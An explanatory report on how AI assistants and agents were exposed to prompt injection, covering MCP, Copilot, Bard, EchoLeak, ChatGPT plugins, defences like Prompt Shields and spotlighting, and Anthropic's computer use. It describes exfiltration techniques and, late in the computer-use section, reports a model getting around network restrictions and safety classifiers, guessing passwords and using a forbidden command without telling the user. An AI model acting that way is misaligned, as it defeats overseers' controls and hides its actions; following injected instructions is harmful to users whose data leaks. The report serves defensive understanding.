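Function calling left developers to write a separate connection for every service. In November 2024, Anthropic released a common standard for these connections, the Model Context Protocol. *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* argues that separate connections had made it hard to connect AI systems to more data sources. A company or hobbyist can publish a server that offers tools, and any compatible application can use them. The application developer may therefore be running tools that someone else wrote and described.

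The front page of the first Model Context Protocol (2024) specification says that "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", where the host is the application that contains the model. This is not a formal requirement, because the specification gives words such as "must" their formal meaning only when they are in capital letters. The page on tools does use capitals, saying that there "SHOULD" always be a human who can refuse a tool request. In technical standards, SHOULD marks a recommendation that developers may set aside for good reason.

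The same page of the Model Context Protocol sets firmer requirements for servers than for applications. Servers MUST check the inputs they receive, control access and limit how often the model can call a tool. Applications SHOULD ask users to confirm sensitive operations and show them the inputs before sending anything to the server. In the email example, seeing the inputs would give the user a chance to notice that the address isn't Anya's.

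According to the specification, the protocol "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". The protocol carries messages between programs, so a server that receives a request to send an email cannot detect whether a person clicked "approve" or the application approved the request automatically.

Asking for consent once may not be enough. Willison relayed a warning that a tool can look safe when the user approves it, then change a few days later and start sending the user's API keys (passwords for software services) to an attacker. A malicious server can also interfere with requests meant for a trusted one. Users can combine servers that nobody has tested together, which carries the same risk of leaks as combining ChatGPT plugins.

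A later version of the Model Context Protocol tells developers to treat descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. However, the July release of the Model Context Protocol (2026) still only recommends the human check, using the word SHOULD. By then, monthly downloads of the protocol's developer kits had passed 400 million, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

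### Limiting the damage when the model fails

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, treats the developer's part in unsafe actions as a separate vulnerability. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines this vulnerability as one that allows damaging actions in response to a model's unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output, whatever caused that output. The developer may have given the model too many functions or permissions, or too much freedom to act without approval.

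OWASP gives the example of an assistant that summarises a user's incoming mail but uses an extension that can also send messages. A malicious email gets the model to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it. The developer could have prevented this by choosing an extension that only reads mail, logging in to the email service with read-only permission, or making the user press "send" on every draft. The read-only login is especially strong because the email service blocks sending even if both the model and the application fail.

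The best argument for giving developers most of the responsibility for actions is that they can keep a summarising assistant from sending mail without fixing the model. The argument is weaker for an assistant that must read and reply to messages, since the developer cannot remove either function. The safety of such a product still depends on the model's resistance to attack and on the user's attention.

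Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that excessive agency rose from sixth to third in OWASP's ranking in August 2026. OWASP (2026) drew on hundreds of experts and thousands of real incidents for the new edition. But the ranking depends heavily on expert judgement. Prompt injection came first, although incident numbers alone would not have put it in the top ten. The rise is therefore better evidence that security specialists worry about what models can do than that developers have become more careless.

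Some model makers have started to build the checks into their own platforms. Mistral AI's *Human-in-the-loop* describes a setting that pauses the conversation before chosen tools run, such as one that sends an email, so that a person or the developer's system can approve or deny each request. The developer no longer has to design the pause, but still has to switch it on for the right tools.

The model maker can also block a model's calls to tools that the developer never offered. *The unauthorized tool call problem* (2026), a post from the AI company Answer.AI, describes a model calling a function that the user had not permitted it to use, and reproduces the problem with a Claude model. The post argues that the API should block such calls, as OpenAI's does. Developers can check for them in their own code, but a check in the API would also protect users whose developers forget.

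## How did Google and Microsoft present assistants that read users' email and files?

In 2023, Microsoft and Google added language models to their office software. The assistants could search a person's emails and documents, which usually contain far more private information than the public web pages ChatGPT's browser could open. Each company ran the email service, the file storage and the assistant, so responsibility for safety was less divided than with function calling.

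The announcements focused on privacy. Both companies promised not to train their models on customers' data without permission, and Microsoft promised that its assistant would respect existing access rights. Neither company warned that a stranger could send an email containing instructions for the assistant.

### What the assistants could read and do

Microsoft (2023) announced Microsoft 365 Copilot on 16 March 2023, a week before OpenAI launched ChatGPT plugins. Copilot connected GPT-4 to programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams, and to Microsoft Graph, a service that links a company's emails, calendars, chats, documents and contacts. An employee could type "Tell my team how we updated the product strategy", and Copilot would write an update based on that morning's meetings and messages.

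Copilot mostly produced summaries and drafts. Microsoft told users, "You decide what to keep, modify or discard." In a companion post, Microsoft suggested asking Copilot in Outlook to invite everyone to a lunch, presumably by drafting an invitation for the user to check. Twenty customers were testing Copilot at the time.

Microsoft launched a preview of Bing Chat Enterprise, a version of Bing Chat for workplaces, on 18 July 2023. Mehdi and Spataro (2023) explained in *Furthering our AI ambitions* that it drew its answers from the web. It did not search the company's emails or files, so the main private information at risk was whatever employees typed into it. Mehdi and Spataro described Microsoft 365 Copilot, which 600 business customers already had, as having all the abilities of Bing Chat Enterprise plus access to business data. Copilot could therefore bring private emails and text from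 public web pages into the same conversation.

Pappu (2023), in *Now Available*, announced the general availability of Duet AI, the assistant for Google's Workspace office suite, on 29 August. Google later renamed it Gemini. Duet AI could draft replies, and it would soon be able to build a presentation from a user's files in Drive and emails in Gmail. Google also planned features that would act with less supervision. One would take meeting notes and send a summary to everyone who attended, and another would join a meeting in the user's place and deliver a message.

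Three weeks later, Google launched extensions for Bard, its consumer chatbot. The extensions let Bard "find and show" information from Gmail, Docs, Drive, Maps, YouTube and Google's flight and hotel search, according to *Bard can now connect to your Google apps and services* (Pinsky, 2023). Someone planning a trip could have Bard pick out suitable dates from an email thread and then look up flights. Pinsky did not describe any way for Bard to send an email or book the flight.

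### What the promises protected

The companies made four main promises, each of which dealt with a particular way for private information to reach the wrong person.

| Promise | Risk it addressed | Where the company made it |
|---|---|---|
| No training on customer data | A model might repeat one customer's information to another | All four launches, although Google allowed training with permission in Duet AI |
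| No human review | The vendor's staff might read private content | Bing Chat Enterprise and Bard Extensions |
| Existing permissions apply | Colleagues might see files that nobody had shared with them | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
| The user can switch off access | The assistant might read files that the user wanted to keep away from it | Bard Extensions |

The permission promise works because Copilot searches with the access rights of the person asking. If a manager has not shared a salary spreadsheet with an employee, Copilot cannot use it to answer that employee's questions. For Duet AI, Pappu made the related promise that no other user would see a person's data.

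SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that Bard's extensions were opt-in and that users could turn them on or off for each application.

Business customers had good reason to want these promises. Microsoft wrote in the Copilot announcement that "data leakage is a concern for customers", and Mehdi and Spataro warned that employees who used consumer AI tools for work could unintentionally put sensitive data at risk. Devlin (2023), in *Why Bing Chat Enterprise's Reveal was so Security-Focused*, described Microsoft as going to great pains to reassure companies anxious about data protection. Hospitals and public agencies also had to meet legal requirements before they could use such a product.

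Some of the promises depended on the user's choices. 9to5Google (2023) called "without permission" the key point in Google's commitment not to train its general models on Workspace data. On 16 October 2026, Google updated Pinsky's announcement with a note about newer features that connect Workspace to its other services. If users turn these features on, Google processes their Workspace data to personalise those services. Depending on the user's settings, it can also train generative models on that data, and people may review it in limited circumstances. Google has not broken its 2023 promise about Bard, since users must opt in, but the promise no longer covers every way Google may use the same emails.

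### The missing outsider

All four promises concern the vendor, colleagues or the user's own choices, and none covers an outsider who writes something the assistant later reads. An email from a stranger passes every permission check because the recipient is entitled to read it. If the email contains hidden instructions and the assistant follows them, it acts with the user's access to other emails and files. This can happen even if the vendor keeps its promises about training and human review. Switching off access to email would prevent the attack, but the user would lose the feature.

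None of the launch announcements mentioned this danger. Microsoft's Copilot posts discussed harmful content, bias and factual mistakes. Mehdi and Spataro promised that data in Bing Chat Enterprise "will not leak outside the organization", although the product read web pages that anyone could have written. Pappu mentioned new protections against cyber threats in Workspace generally, and Pinsky described a button for checking Bard's answers against Google Search.

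Security specialists at both companies knew about the problem by the summer of 2023. In July, two months before it gave Bard access to Gmail, Google published a report, *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI* (Fabian and Crisp, 2023), which put "prompt attacks" first in its list of common attacks on AI systems. SecurityWeek described one of Google's examples, in which an email service uses a language model to detect phishing. The attacker adds a paragraph to the email in white text on a white background, telling the model to classify the email as legitimate.

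On 7 August, Microsoft's AI Red Team described prompt injection as a new vulnerability that needed special attention, but did not discuss assistants that read email. OpenAI had already mentioned prompt injection when it launched plugins in March, so a company could evidently acknowledge the risk publicly and still release the product.

### The Bard leak

Johann Rehberger, who had also found ways to extract data from ChatGPT, reported a data leak in Bard to Google on 19 September 2023, the day Bard Extensions launched. In the demonstration described in Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard*, a user chatted with Bard and then brought a shared Google document into the conversation. Instructions in the document made Bard put the user's earlier words into the address of an image, the same kind of leak that affected ChatGPT.

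Google had tried to prevent such leaks by allowing images only from certain locations, including its own domains. But it also let customers run small programs on those domains, and Rehberger used one to receive the data.

The demonstration exposed the user's conversation with Bard, not their mailbox, though the conversation could include details from Gmail. Rehberger was particularly concerned that attackers could send emails or share documents without the recipient's consent. The recipient would still have to bring the shared document into a conversation, perhaps by asking Bard to search for something on the same subject.

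On 19 October, after Rehberger asked about progress, Google confirmed that it had fixed the problem but did not explain how. Bard still displayed images, so Rehberger guessed that Google had started filtering data out of the image addresses.

The leak could happen even if Google kept all of Pinsky's promises that reviewers would not read users' files and that Google would not use them for advertising or training.

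### When the companies began to name the danger

A week after confirming the fix, Google (2023) published rules for rewarding people who report flaws in its AI products. The rules covered prompt injections that are "invisible to victims" and change a victim's account or anything in it. Google thus acknowledged the danger in a document written for security researchers rather than for the assistants' users.

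Google's message to customers changed more slowly. In *Boosting productivity and creativity with Duet AI in Google Workspace*, published on 8 November 2023, Kim (2023) promised a "behind the scenes" look at security and privacy. Kim explained that Google used a customer's content to answer that customer's requests and not to train models, and listed Duet AI's security certifications. The post did not discuss hostile emails or documents, although Google had fixed the Bard leak less than three weeks earlier.

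In early 2024, the security company HiddenLayer reported similar weaknesses in the link between Gemini and Workspace. It told SC Media that an attacker who knew someone was planning a trip could name a document "Travel itinerary" to make Gemini more likely to retrieve it. A Google spokesperson replied that the company trained its models to defend against prompt injection and regularly tested them with red teams.

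On 28 March 2024, Microsoft released a preview of Prompt Shields, a detector for indirect attacks, and explained these attacks in more detail than the brief definition in its paper for the UK summit. *Azure AI announces Prompt Shields for Jailbreak and Indirect prompt injection attacks* (Zarfati, 2024) describes an imagined "Email Copilot" that can read messages but not write them. An attacker, Eve, sends Bob a long, ordinary-looking email. Text near the end tells the assistant to find a password reset link in Bob's inbox and pass it to an outside website. When Bob asks for a summary, the assistant may do so, which would let Eve take over his account.

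Zarfati wrote that even an application that could only read a user's data could lead to "a complete account takeover". He advised developers to treat preventing indirect attacks and limiting what their assistants could do as separate tasks.

The announcement was for developers building their own products on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Zarfati's Email Copilot was hypothetical, but it worked much like the assistant Microsoft had announced a year earlier, which also summarised email threads. Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's work on responsible AI products, told Bloomberg that "you can't rely on the model alone" (Davalos, 2024, *Microsoft knows you love tricking its AI chatbots into doing weird stuff*).

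### How the detection tools worked

Prompt Shields checks text before it reaches the model and blocks anything that looks like an attack. In autumn 2023, Microsoft released a detector for users' own attempts to break the rules. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) explains that the March 2024 release extended the detector to outside content, such as emails and documents.

Outside content is harder to check because malicious text may look like an ordinary request. Zarfati's example was a request to forward important emails to a certain address. It may be harmless if the user types it, but not if it arrives in a stranger's message, so the detector has to consider where the text came from.

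Microsoft also introduced spotlighting, a set of techniques for marking outside text so that the model can distinguish it from instructions. The simplest version puts special markers before and after an email. A stronger version, datamarking, inserts a marker throughout the text. With a caret as the marker, "Please send the report" becomes "Please^send^the^report", and the developer tells the model not to follow instructions written that way.

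In April 2024, Microsoft reported that spotlighting had reduced the success rate of these attacks from more than 20% to below the level its tests could detect. An attacker who knows about the marking can still try attacks that Microsoft's tests did not include. Microsoft made Prompt Shields generally available on 3 September 2024 (Shao, 2024, *Azure AI announces Prompt Shields GA*).

### EchoLeak

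In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Labs told Microsoft about a serious flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which they called EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). An attacker could send an employee a single email and make Copilot leak sensitive information from its conversation with that employee, who did not have to click anything.

*EchoLeak* (2025), a case study published that September, describes how the attack of the same name got past three defences: Microsoft's classifier for indirect prompt injection, a filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a rule that stopped Copilot from loading content from unknown websites. The attack got around the last of these by sending the data through a Microsoft Teams service that Copilot was allowed to contact. Rehberger had used one of Google's own services for the same purpose in 2023.

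Microsoft finished patching EchoLeak in May 2025, about four months after Aim Labs contacted the company, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Google had fixed the Bard leak within a month. Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. Microsoft said that no attackers had accessed sensitive user data, Windows Central reported, and the case study also found no sign of attacks outside the researchers' tests. Willison described EchoLeak as an extended version of leaks that researchers had already found in a dozen products.

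Permissions limited what EchoLeak could expose. Copilot could not retrieve a file that the targeted employee had no right to open, so one email to a junior employee would not have exposed the whole company's records. This protection is most useful in companies that control access carefully. It helps much less if the target is a senior executive or if the company has shared sensitive folders with everyone.

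Permissions do not protect users from an attacker who only wants to deceive them. SecurityWeek's *Google Gemini Tricked Into Showing Phishing Message Hidden in Email* describes a case that Marco Figueroa reported through Mozilla's bug bounty programme in 2025. Hidden text in an email made Google's Workspace assistant add a false warning to its summary. The assistant did not have to open another file or send anything, and the user might have trusted the warning because it came from Google's assistant.

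Google now tells Workspace users about prompt injection on a public help page. Gemini may leave a malicious email out of a summary or decline to answer, and Google advises caution with files from unknown senders. The advice is sensible but hard to follow, because people often ask for a summary to avoid reading the messages themselves.

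## Why did Anthropic release computer use in 2024 while calling it error-prone?

The office assistants from Microsoft and Google could use only the functions their makers had connected to them. On 22 October 2024, Anthropic released computer use, a feature that let its model Claude operate ordinary software by looking at the screen and using a mouse and keyboard. It was a public beta, open to any developer who used Anthropic's API. *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) calls the feature "at times cumbersome and error-prone" and says the company was releasing it early to get feedback from developers.

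Anthropic saw the model's limited abilities as a reason to release computer use in 2024. It expected to add the feature to its models at some point, and thought it safer to find the problems in a weak model than in a strong one.

### How Claude operated a computer

Developers had to provide their own computer and send Claude screenshots from it, as Willison (2024) pointed out in *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability*. Anthropic's current developer guide, *Computer use tool*, gives the example of a user who asks Claude to save a picture of a cat to the desktop.

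1. The developer's software sends Claude the request and tells it which actions are available, such as taking a screenshot, clicking and typing.
2. Claude asks for a screenshot. The software takes one and sends back the image.
3. Claude finds the web browser's icon in the image and requests a left click 512 pixels from the left edge and 742 from the top.
4. The software clicks there and sends a new screenshot, which should show an open browser.
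5. Claude requests more clicks and some typing, checks the results, and stops when it judges that the picture is on the desktop.

Claude had to learn to measure distances on the screen, because a click a few pixels out can miss a button. According to Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*, the company trained Claude on just a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and was surprised by how quickly it learned to use others. For safety, Claude had no internet access during this training. OpenAI had been less cautious with WebGPT, which used the live web throughout its training.

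Claude worked from a series of screenshots, so it could miss a notification that appeared only briefly. It also had trouble scrolling, dragging and zooming.

Computer use also made it harder for developers to control what the model did. With function calling, the model sends an email by requesting a function such as send_email, and the developer's code can block that request. A request to click at a certain point could open a browser or send an email, depending on what is on the screen, so the code can't enforce a rule such as "no outgoing email" unless it also analyses the screen. The developer can still restrict the machine itself, for example by blocking most websites or leaving the email account logged out.

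### How often it succeeded

Anthropic tested computer use on OSWorld, a set of tasks in real desktop and web applications. Claude completed 14.9% of them using only screenshots. The next-best system completed 7.8%, and people completed about 72%. When Anthropic improved the prompt and allowed 50 steps per task instead of 15, Claude's score rose to 22%.

Success rates for different types of task varied widely around the average. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum*, which describes the new model's abilities and safety tests, reports that with 15 steps Claude completed 54% of operating system tasks but only 8% of office software tasks. The 54% figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 34% to 74%.

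Claude also made mistakes while Anthropic was recording its launch demonstrations. It once stopped a long screen recording, and all the footage was lost. Another time it left a coding task to look at photos of Yellowstone National Park.

By August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 86%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces results checked by the benchmark's maintainers. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because XLANG Lab, which maintains OSWorld, had since fixed more than 300 problems with the benchmark, and the later test allowed 100 steps. Even so, models had clearly become much better at these tasks.

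Agents were still unreliable on longer jobs. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduced 108 tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours, such as submitting an expenses claim using receipts, emails and bank records. Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 83.5% on the older benchmark, but it completed only 20.6% of these tasks. The agents usually handled individual clicks well, but they failed because they forgot constraints, missed information that arrived partway through, or guessed when they should have asked the user.

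### The argument from the safety levels

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties the safeguards on a model to the catastrophic harm it might cause, and groups these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In October 2024, Anthropic's models were at ASL-2, meaning the company had found no signs of catastrophic risk and considered its existing safeguards sufficient. ASL-3 adds protections that make a model harder to use for catastrophic harm and make its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, harder to steal. Anthropic reserved ASL-4 for still more dangerous models.

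Anthropic's case for releasing computer use had four steps:

- Computer use mainly helps a model apply skills it already has, so the chief concern is present-day harm such as spam or fraud.
- The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained at ASL-2 even with computer use.
- Future models will need ASL-3 or ASL-4 safeguards, and computer use might make their risks worse.
- It is therefore "likely better to introduce computer use now" and start dealing with its problems before the stakes are too high.

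The addendum supports the second step by considering three kinds of extreme risk. Computer use would not help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon unless the model also had the relevant knowledge, which Anthropic tested for separately. It might let novices run hacking programs, but people who needed that much help probably lacked the other knowledge required for an extreme attack. Anthropic thought that skill at software engineering was a better warning sign than skill at computer use that a model could act dangerously on its own.

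OpenAI's researchers had also argued that WebGPT was too weak to be dangerous. Anthropic made its case more carefully, because it gave a reason for each kind of risk and had tested the model's knowledge and skills, though it called some of the reasoning preliminary.

However, the safety levels cover only catastrophic risks. A model can belong at ASL-2 and still send someone's tax records to a thief. The low stakes for society as a whole in 2024 didn't necessarily extend to a person whose computer Claude was using.

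Claude's frequent errors gave users some protection, since it would often fail to carry out an attacker's instructions too. But an attack might need only a step or two, such as deleting a folder, and Claude did best at operating system tasks. Its low average score on OSWorld is therefore weak evidence that it would have failed at a simple attack.

### What Anthropic disclosed and advised

Anthropic warned at launch that Claude might encounter prompt injections in screenshots from internet-connected computers. It had trained the model to resist them, but the addendum describes this training in terms of hostile prompts from users. In computer use, the greater danger was text on a stranger's web page. Anthropic did not publish success rates for either kind of attack.

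It advised developers to start with low-risk tasks and take several precautions:

- Run Claude on a dedicated virtual machine, a simulated computer kept separate from the user's own.
- Limit its access to sensitive data.
- Allow it to reach only the websites it needs.
- Have a person supervise sensitive tasks.

The first three are technical limits, but they conflict with some of the uses Anthropic was promoting. For example, the launch post included the request "use data from my computer and online to fill out this form", which a developer could not support while keeping Claude away from the user's data.

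The US and UK governments' AI safety institutes jointly tested the upgraded model before its release. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, also assessed it. Anthropic did not say whether any of these tests covered computer use.

Anthropic's red-teamers found that people might use computer use to create accounts in bulk, distribute content on a large scale, get around age checks and submit abusive forms. Anthropic did not consider any of these risks imminent. It built classifiers to detect when a customer was using the feature and whether harm was occurring.

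Anthropic launched computer use two weeks before the US presidential election. It monitored requests for election-related activity and steered Claude away from posting on social media, registering web domains and using government websites. It took these precautions even though it did not think computer use yet added much to the risk of election interference.

### Reactions to the launch

Sherwood News' *Anthropic's new Claude AI can control your computer* described the company as defending its release of the feature before it fully understood how people could misuse it. Willison thought the safety and security concerns were obvious and pointed to Anthropic's own warning about prompt injection. Two days after the launch, Martin (2024) examined that risk for HiddenLayer in *Indirect Prompt Injection of Claude Computer Use*, and noted that Anthropic's sample software let Claude run system commands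 as well as use the mouse and keyboard, which gave an attacker more capabilities to exploit.

Anthropic could hardly dispute Sherwood News' description, since one purpose of the beta was to learn about problems. It is harder to justify exposing people outside the beta to its risks. Developers who joined had at least had the chance to read the warnings, but the people who might receive spam from a misused agent, or whose websites might fill with fake accounts, had not agreed to take part in a test.

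### Would computer use have arrived anyway?

Anthropic compared releasing computer use in 2024 with adding it later to a more dangerous model. It did not discuss never adding it. The comparison makes sense only if Anthropic or a competitor was going to introduce the ability anyway.

Later events mostly support this assumption. OpenAI launched Operator three months after Anthropic's release, and by the end of July 2025 Yutori's list included models from OpenAI and ByteDance with scores above 30%. A year later, models from Meta, H Company, MiniMax, Alibaba and Moonshot had all passed 73%. So many companies would probably not have succeeded this quickly if they had depended on Anthropic to develop the ability. Other systems were also attempting OSWorld before Anthropic's launch.

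Anthropic may still have sped up competitors' work on computer use. It advertised Claude as the first frontier model to offer the feature in public beta, and a public success gives competitors a reason to hurry. The scores cannot show how long those competitors would otherwise have taken.

Anthropic did not have to release computer use as a public beta, even if the ability itself was inevitable. Six companies, including Asana and DoorDash, had begun to explore computer use by launch day. Anthropic could have learned from a small group like this for longer, although it would have seen fewer kinds of use and probably fewer attacks.

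### Did the early problems resemble the later ones?

Practising on a weak model is useful if it fails in roughly the same ways as a strong one. Prompt injection is a good example. In 2024 the danger was that Claude would follow instructions on a web page, and Anthropic was still defending its agents against that in 2026. The abuses its red-teamers found in 2024 also remained relevant. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a test of 112 harmful computer tasks, covering surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse. Opus 5 refused about 94% of them without additional safeguards, compared with 82% for Claude Opus 4.8.

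The model's own mistakes changed much more. A model that stops to look at holiday photos has lost track of its task. By 2026, Anthropic was also seeing models pursue tasks too persistently. When it monitored its staff's use of Opus 5, it found rare cases in which the model tried to get around network restrictions or safety classifiers to finish what a user had asked for. An early version guessed passwords after it was accidentally logged out of a service. A nearly final version fetched a web page with a command its instructions had forbidden and did not tell the user.

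Anthropic found attempts to get around classifiers and network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored, and concluded that the model was trying to complete users' tasks rather than pursue goals of its own. These attempts were not specific to controlling a desktop. The 2024 model was far less capable of finding such workarounds, so watching it misclick would have taught Anthropic little about preventing them.

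### Did the lessons arrive in time?

Anthropic launched computer use on a model at ASL-2 and had seven months to learn from it before releasing a more dangerous model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) accompanied Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's first model with those protections. Anthropic's documentation for Claude 4 models still described computer use as a beta and told developers to isolate the machine and keep login details away from the model.

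Defences against prompt injection took longer. Anthropic released a Claude extension for the Chrome browser as a research preview in 2025. *Anthropic’s auto-clicking AI Chrome extension raises browser-hijacking concerns* quotes a critic who expected the whole idea of such extensions to be "fatally flawed". With Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported significant progress since the preview but did not consider the problem solved.

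By July 2026, Anthropic had two additional layers of defence. Software probes inspected what a tool returned, such as a web page, and flagged text that looked like an injected instruction. In some products, a setting called auto mode also used a classifier to check the model's actions and block potentially dangerous ones.

These layers seem to work fairly well with the newest models. In a test of 129 browser scenarios, none of the attacks written by professional red-teamers succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode. In 14 desktop scenarios with probes switched on, an automated attacker succeeded in at least eight against Opus 4.8, which already had ASL-3 protections, but in only one against Opus 5. Anthropic therefore developed usable safeguards, but much of the improvement came more than a year after it began releasing models that needed ASL-3.

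The 2024 beta's contribution is also uncertain. Anthropic tested these defences with hired specialists and automated attackers, which it could have done without giving the public access. Real products probably helped in other ways, for example by letting outside researchers find flaws that Anthropic had missed, as PromptArmor did with Claude Cowork.

### From a separate machine to the user's own

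Anthropic strengthened the model and its classifiers but moved away from the isolation it had recommended in 2024. Claude Cowork normally works on files inside a virtual machine, but Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork* quotes Anthropic's explanation that computer use runs outside it, on the user's actual desktop. This access lets the agent do more for the user but also increases the damage it can do if hijacked.

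Anthropic also brought computer use to Claude Code. Briefly's *Claude Code can now take over your computer to complete tasks* reports that Claude can see anything visible on the screen, including private documents. Anthropic blocks some applications by default, such as trading platforms, and has trained the model to avoid risky actions like moving money. It warns that these safeguards are not absolute and advises users not to work with sensitive data.

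That advice was easier to follow when the users were developers who could set up a separate machine. Most people's own computers contain sensitive data. VentureBeat reports that Willison similarly thought it unfair to expect non-programmers to watch Cowork for signs of prompt injection.

Anthropic still gives much the same guidance as in 2024 to developers who build their own products with computer use. It recommends a dedicated virtual machine or container with minimal privileges and no access to sensitive data. The tool no longer requires a beta setting, and classifiers now scan screenshots for injected instructions. If they find any, they prompt Claude to check whether the instructions came from the user. But Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes follows commands it finds in web pages or images, even when they conflict with the developer's instructions.

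## Did developers release these tools knowing that prompt injection was unsolved?

OpenAI and Anthropic certainly knew, because they warned about prompt injection when they launched plugins, function calling and computer use. Google's security specialists had written about the attack two months before Bard could read Gmail. It is less clear what Microsoft knew when it opened Bing Chat, although the attack already had a name by then. Prompt injection still had no complete fix in late 2026, so a developer that waited for one would not have released these tools by then.

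### Why there is no simple fix

Programmers did find a reliable fix for SQL injection, the older attack on databases. Suppose a website looks up customers by name. In the unsafe version, the program inserts the visitor's text into a command and sends the combined text to the database. A visitor can type a "name" that ends the lookup early and adds a second command, such as one that deletes the customer table. In the safe version, called a parameterised query, the program sends the command with a blank where the name belongs, and sends the name separately. The database then uses the name only as something to search for, whatever it contains.

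A language model receives everything as one sequence of tokens, with no separate slot for data. Developers can label each part of the input and train the model to give some labels priority. But the labels are also tokens, and the model learned to prioritize them from examples, so unusual text can break this behavior. Filters that block known attack phrases can also fail because, as David C points out, an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

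Training the model to ignore every instruction in outside text would make it much less useful. For example, someone who asks an assistant to deal with the requests in their inbox wants it to follow some of them.

Security specialists call a program a "confused deputy" when someone tricks it into using authority that they lack themselves. Programmers can usually repair this flaw, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to assume that an attacker could use any tool the model can use. A language model may be the wrong choice for a system that can't tolerate that risk.

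### From a translation prank to Bing Chat

On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, when told to translate a text, could print a taunt instead if the text asked for one. The next day, Willison (2022) named the attack in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* and compared it to SQL injection. Willison hoped that OpenAI would let developers send instructions and data separately, but a reader replied that one OpenAI model already accepted them separately and was still vulnerable. By April 2023, Willison thought that really separating them was "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with existing models.

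Later that week, pranksters got a recruitment company's Twitter bot to threaten to overthrow the president if he did not support remote work. The day after the bot's release, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection and many other attacks, but had "no idea how to reliably beat" prompt injection.

In these early cases, the attacker typed directly into the system. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres et al., 2023) described and named indirect prompt injection. It first appeared in February 2023, the month Bing Chat launched, and a May version includes tests on GPT-4 and Bing Chat.

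The researchers had built mock assistants that could search, open pages, read and send email, and save notes. They had only prepared material to work with and could not reach real systems. In one test, a malicious email made the assistant forward it to people in the user's address book, so that it could spread to their assistants. In another, the assistant saved an attack in its notes, and the attack took effect again in a later session.

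Researchers tested Bing Chat through a sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser that let the chatbot read whatever page the user had open. They hid text in pages on their own computers to avoid exposing anyone else. In one conversation, Bing Chat coaxed a name out of a researcher posing as a journalist, then urged the researcher to follow a link containing a code based on that name. In other tests, it promised a free gift card as part of a scam or summarised search results wrongly.

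Bing Chat ended a conversation if the user typed a jailbreak, but it didn't block the same kind of text when it came from a web page. Text injected this way usually kept affecting the chatbot for the rest of the conversation. In some tests, Greshake and colleagues gave the chatbot only a goal, and it came up with the persuasion techniques itself.

These were individual demonstrations, so they show that the attacks were possible but not how often they would work. An attack on a programming assistant was much less effective in large programs. Still, Greshake and colleagues had built their mock assistants before Bing Chat or ChatGPT plugins came out, so people outside the companies could foresee the problem without access to the products.

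### What happened when ChatGPT got plugins

Plugins let researchers demonstrate several of these predicted weaknesses on a real product. The first was the leak through images, which Roman Samoilenko discovered in late March and Johann Rehberger found independently a few days later. Willison (2023) reported it on 14 April in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*.

Rehberger reported the leak to OpenAI on 9 April and pointed out that plugins would let an attacker exploit it remotely. OpenAI told him that displaying images this way was a feature and that it planned no changes.

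Rehberger then showed that a web page could make ChatGPT search for flights through Expedia's plugin without the user asking. A journalist reproduced the result for Tom's Hardware in *ChatGPT Plugins Open Security Holes From PDFs, Websites and More*. ChatGPT summarised an article correctly, then started looking for flights from Seattle to Hawaii. An unwanted flight search does little harm, but a grocery plugin might have placed an order.

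In the more serious demonstration, a web page obtained a user's email through Zapier's plugin. Willison (2023), in *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, called it the first working example he had seen of a plugin attack that took private data.

Zapier promptly added a confirmation step that required the user to be logged in. Embrace the Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* says the login mattered because an attacker could otherwise have told ChatGPT to confirm the action itself. The post also says that plugin developers had little or no guidance on which threats they had to handle and which OpenAI would.

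OpenAI later told developers that it would reject plugins that took actions without the user's confirmation. To check, Rehberger looked through the 445 plugins OpenAI had approved. Embrace the Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities* reports that 51 of them used OAuth, which lets one service act on a user's account at another. Rehberger tried a few of these and found more that a hostile page could misuse, in some cases to read personal data or run code on another machine. He concluded that OpenAI did not seem to be enforcing its rule. His sample was too small to show what share of plugins were unsafe, but OpenAI's review had clearly let some through.

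### The partial fix for images

OpenAI began to address the image leak in December 2023, eight months after Rehberger reported it. The day before, he had used the leak to obtain a volunteer's conversation in a live demonstration.

Rehberger found that OpenAI's new check on image addresses blocked his original attack but still let small amounts of data through. Of the 36 letters and digits he tried to send in separate requests, nine got past the check. Willison called the fix "half-baked". The iPhone app did not have the check yet, and OpenAI had not explained how it decided which addresses were safe.

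This delay is harder to defend than the decision to launch plugins. OpenAI could not make GPT-4 immune to hidden instructions, but it controlled the software that loaded images, and blocking images from outside sites would have stopped this leak. Instead, OpenAI added custom GPTs and other features while the leak remained unfixed, and Rehberger thought each one had increased the risk.

### What developers said at launch

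| Launch | What was already public | What the developer said |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat, February 2023 | Direct attacks on GPT-3 applications | Microsoft's safety document did not mention instructions in web pages |
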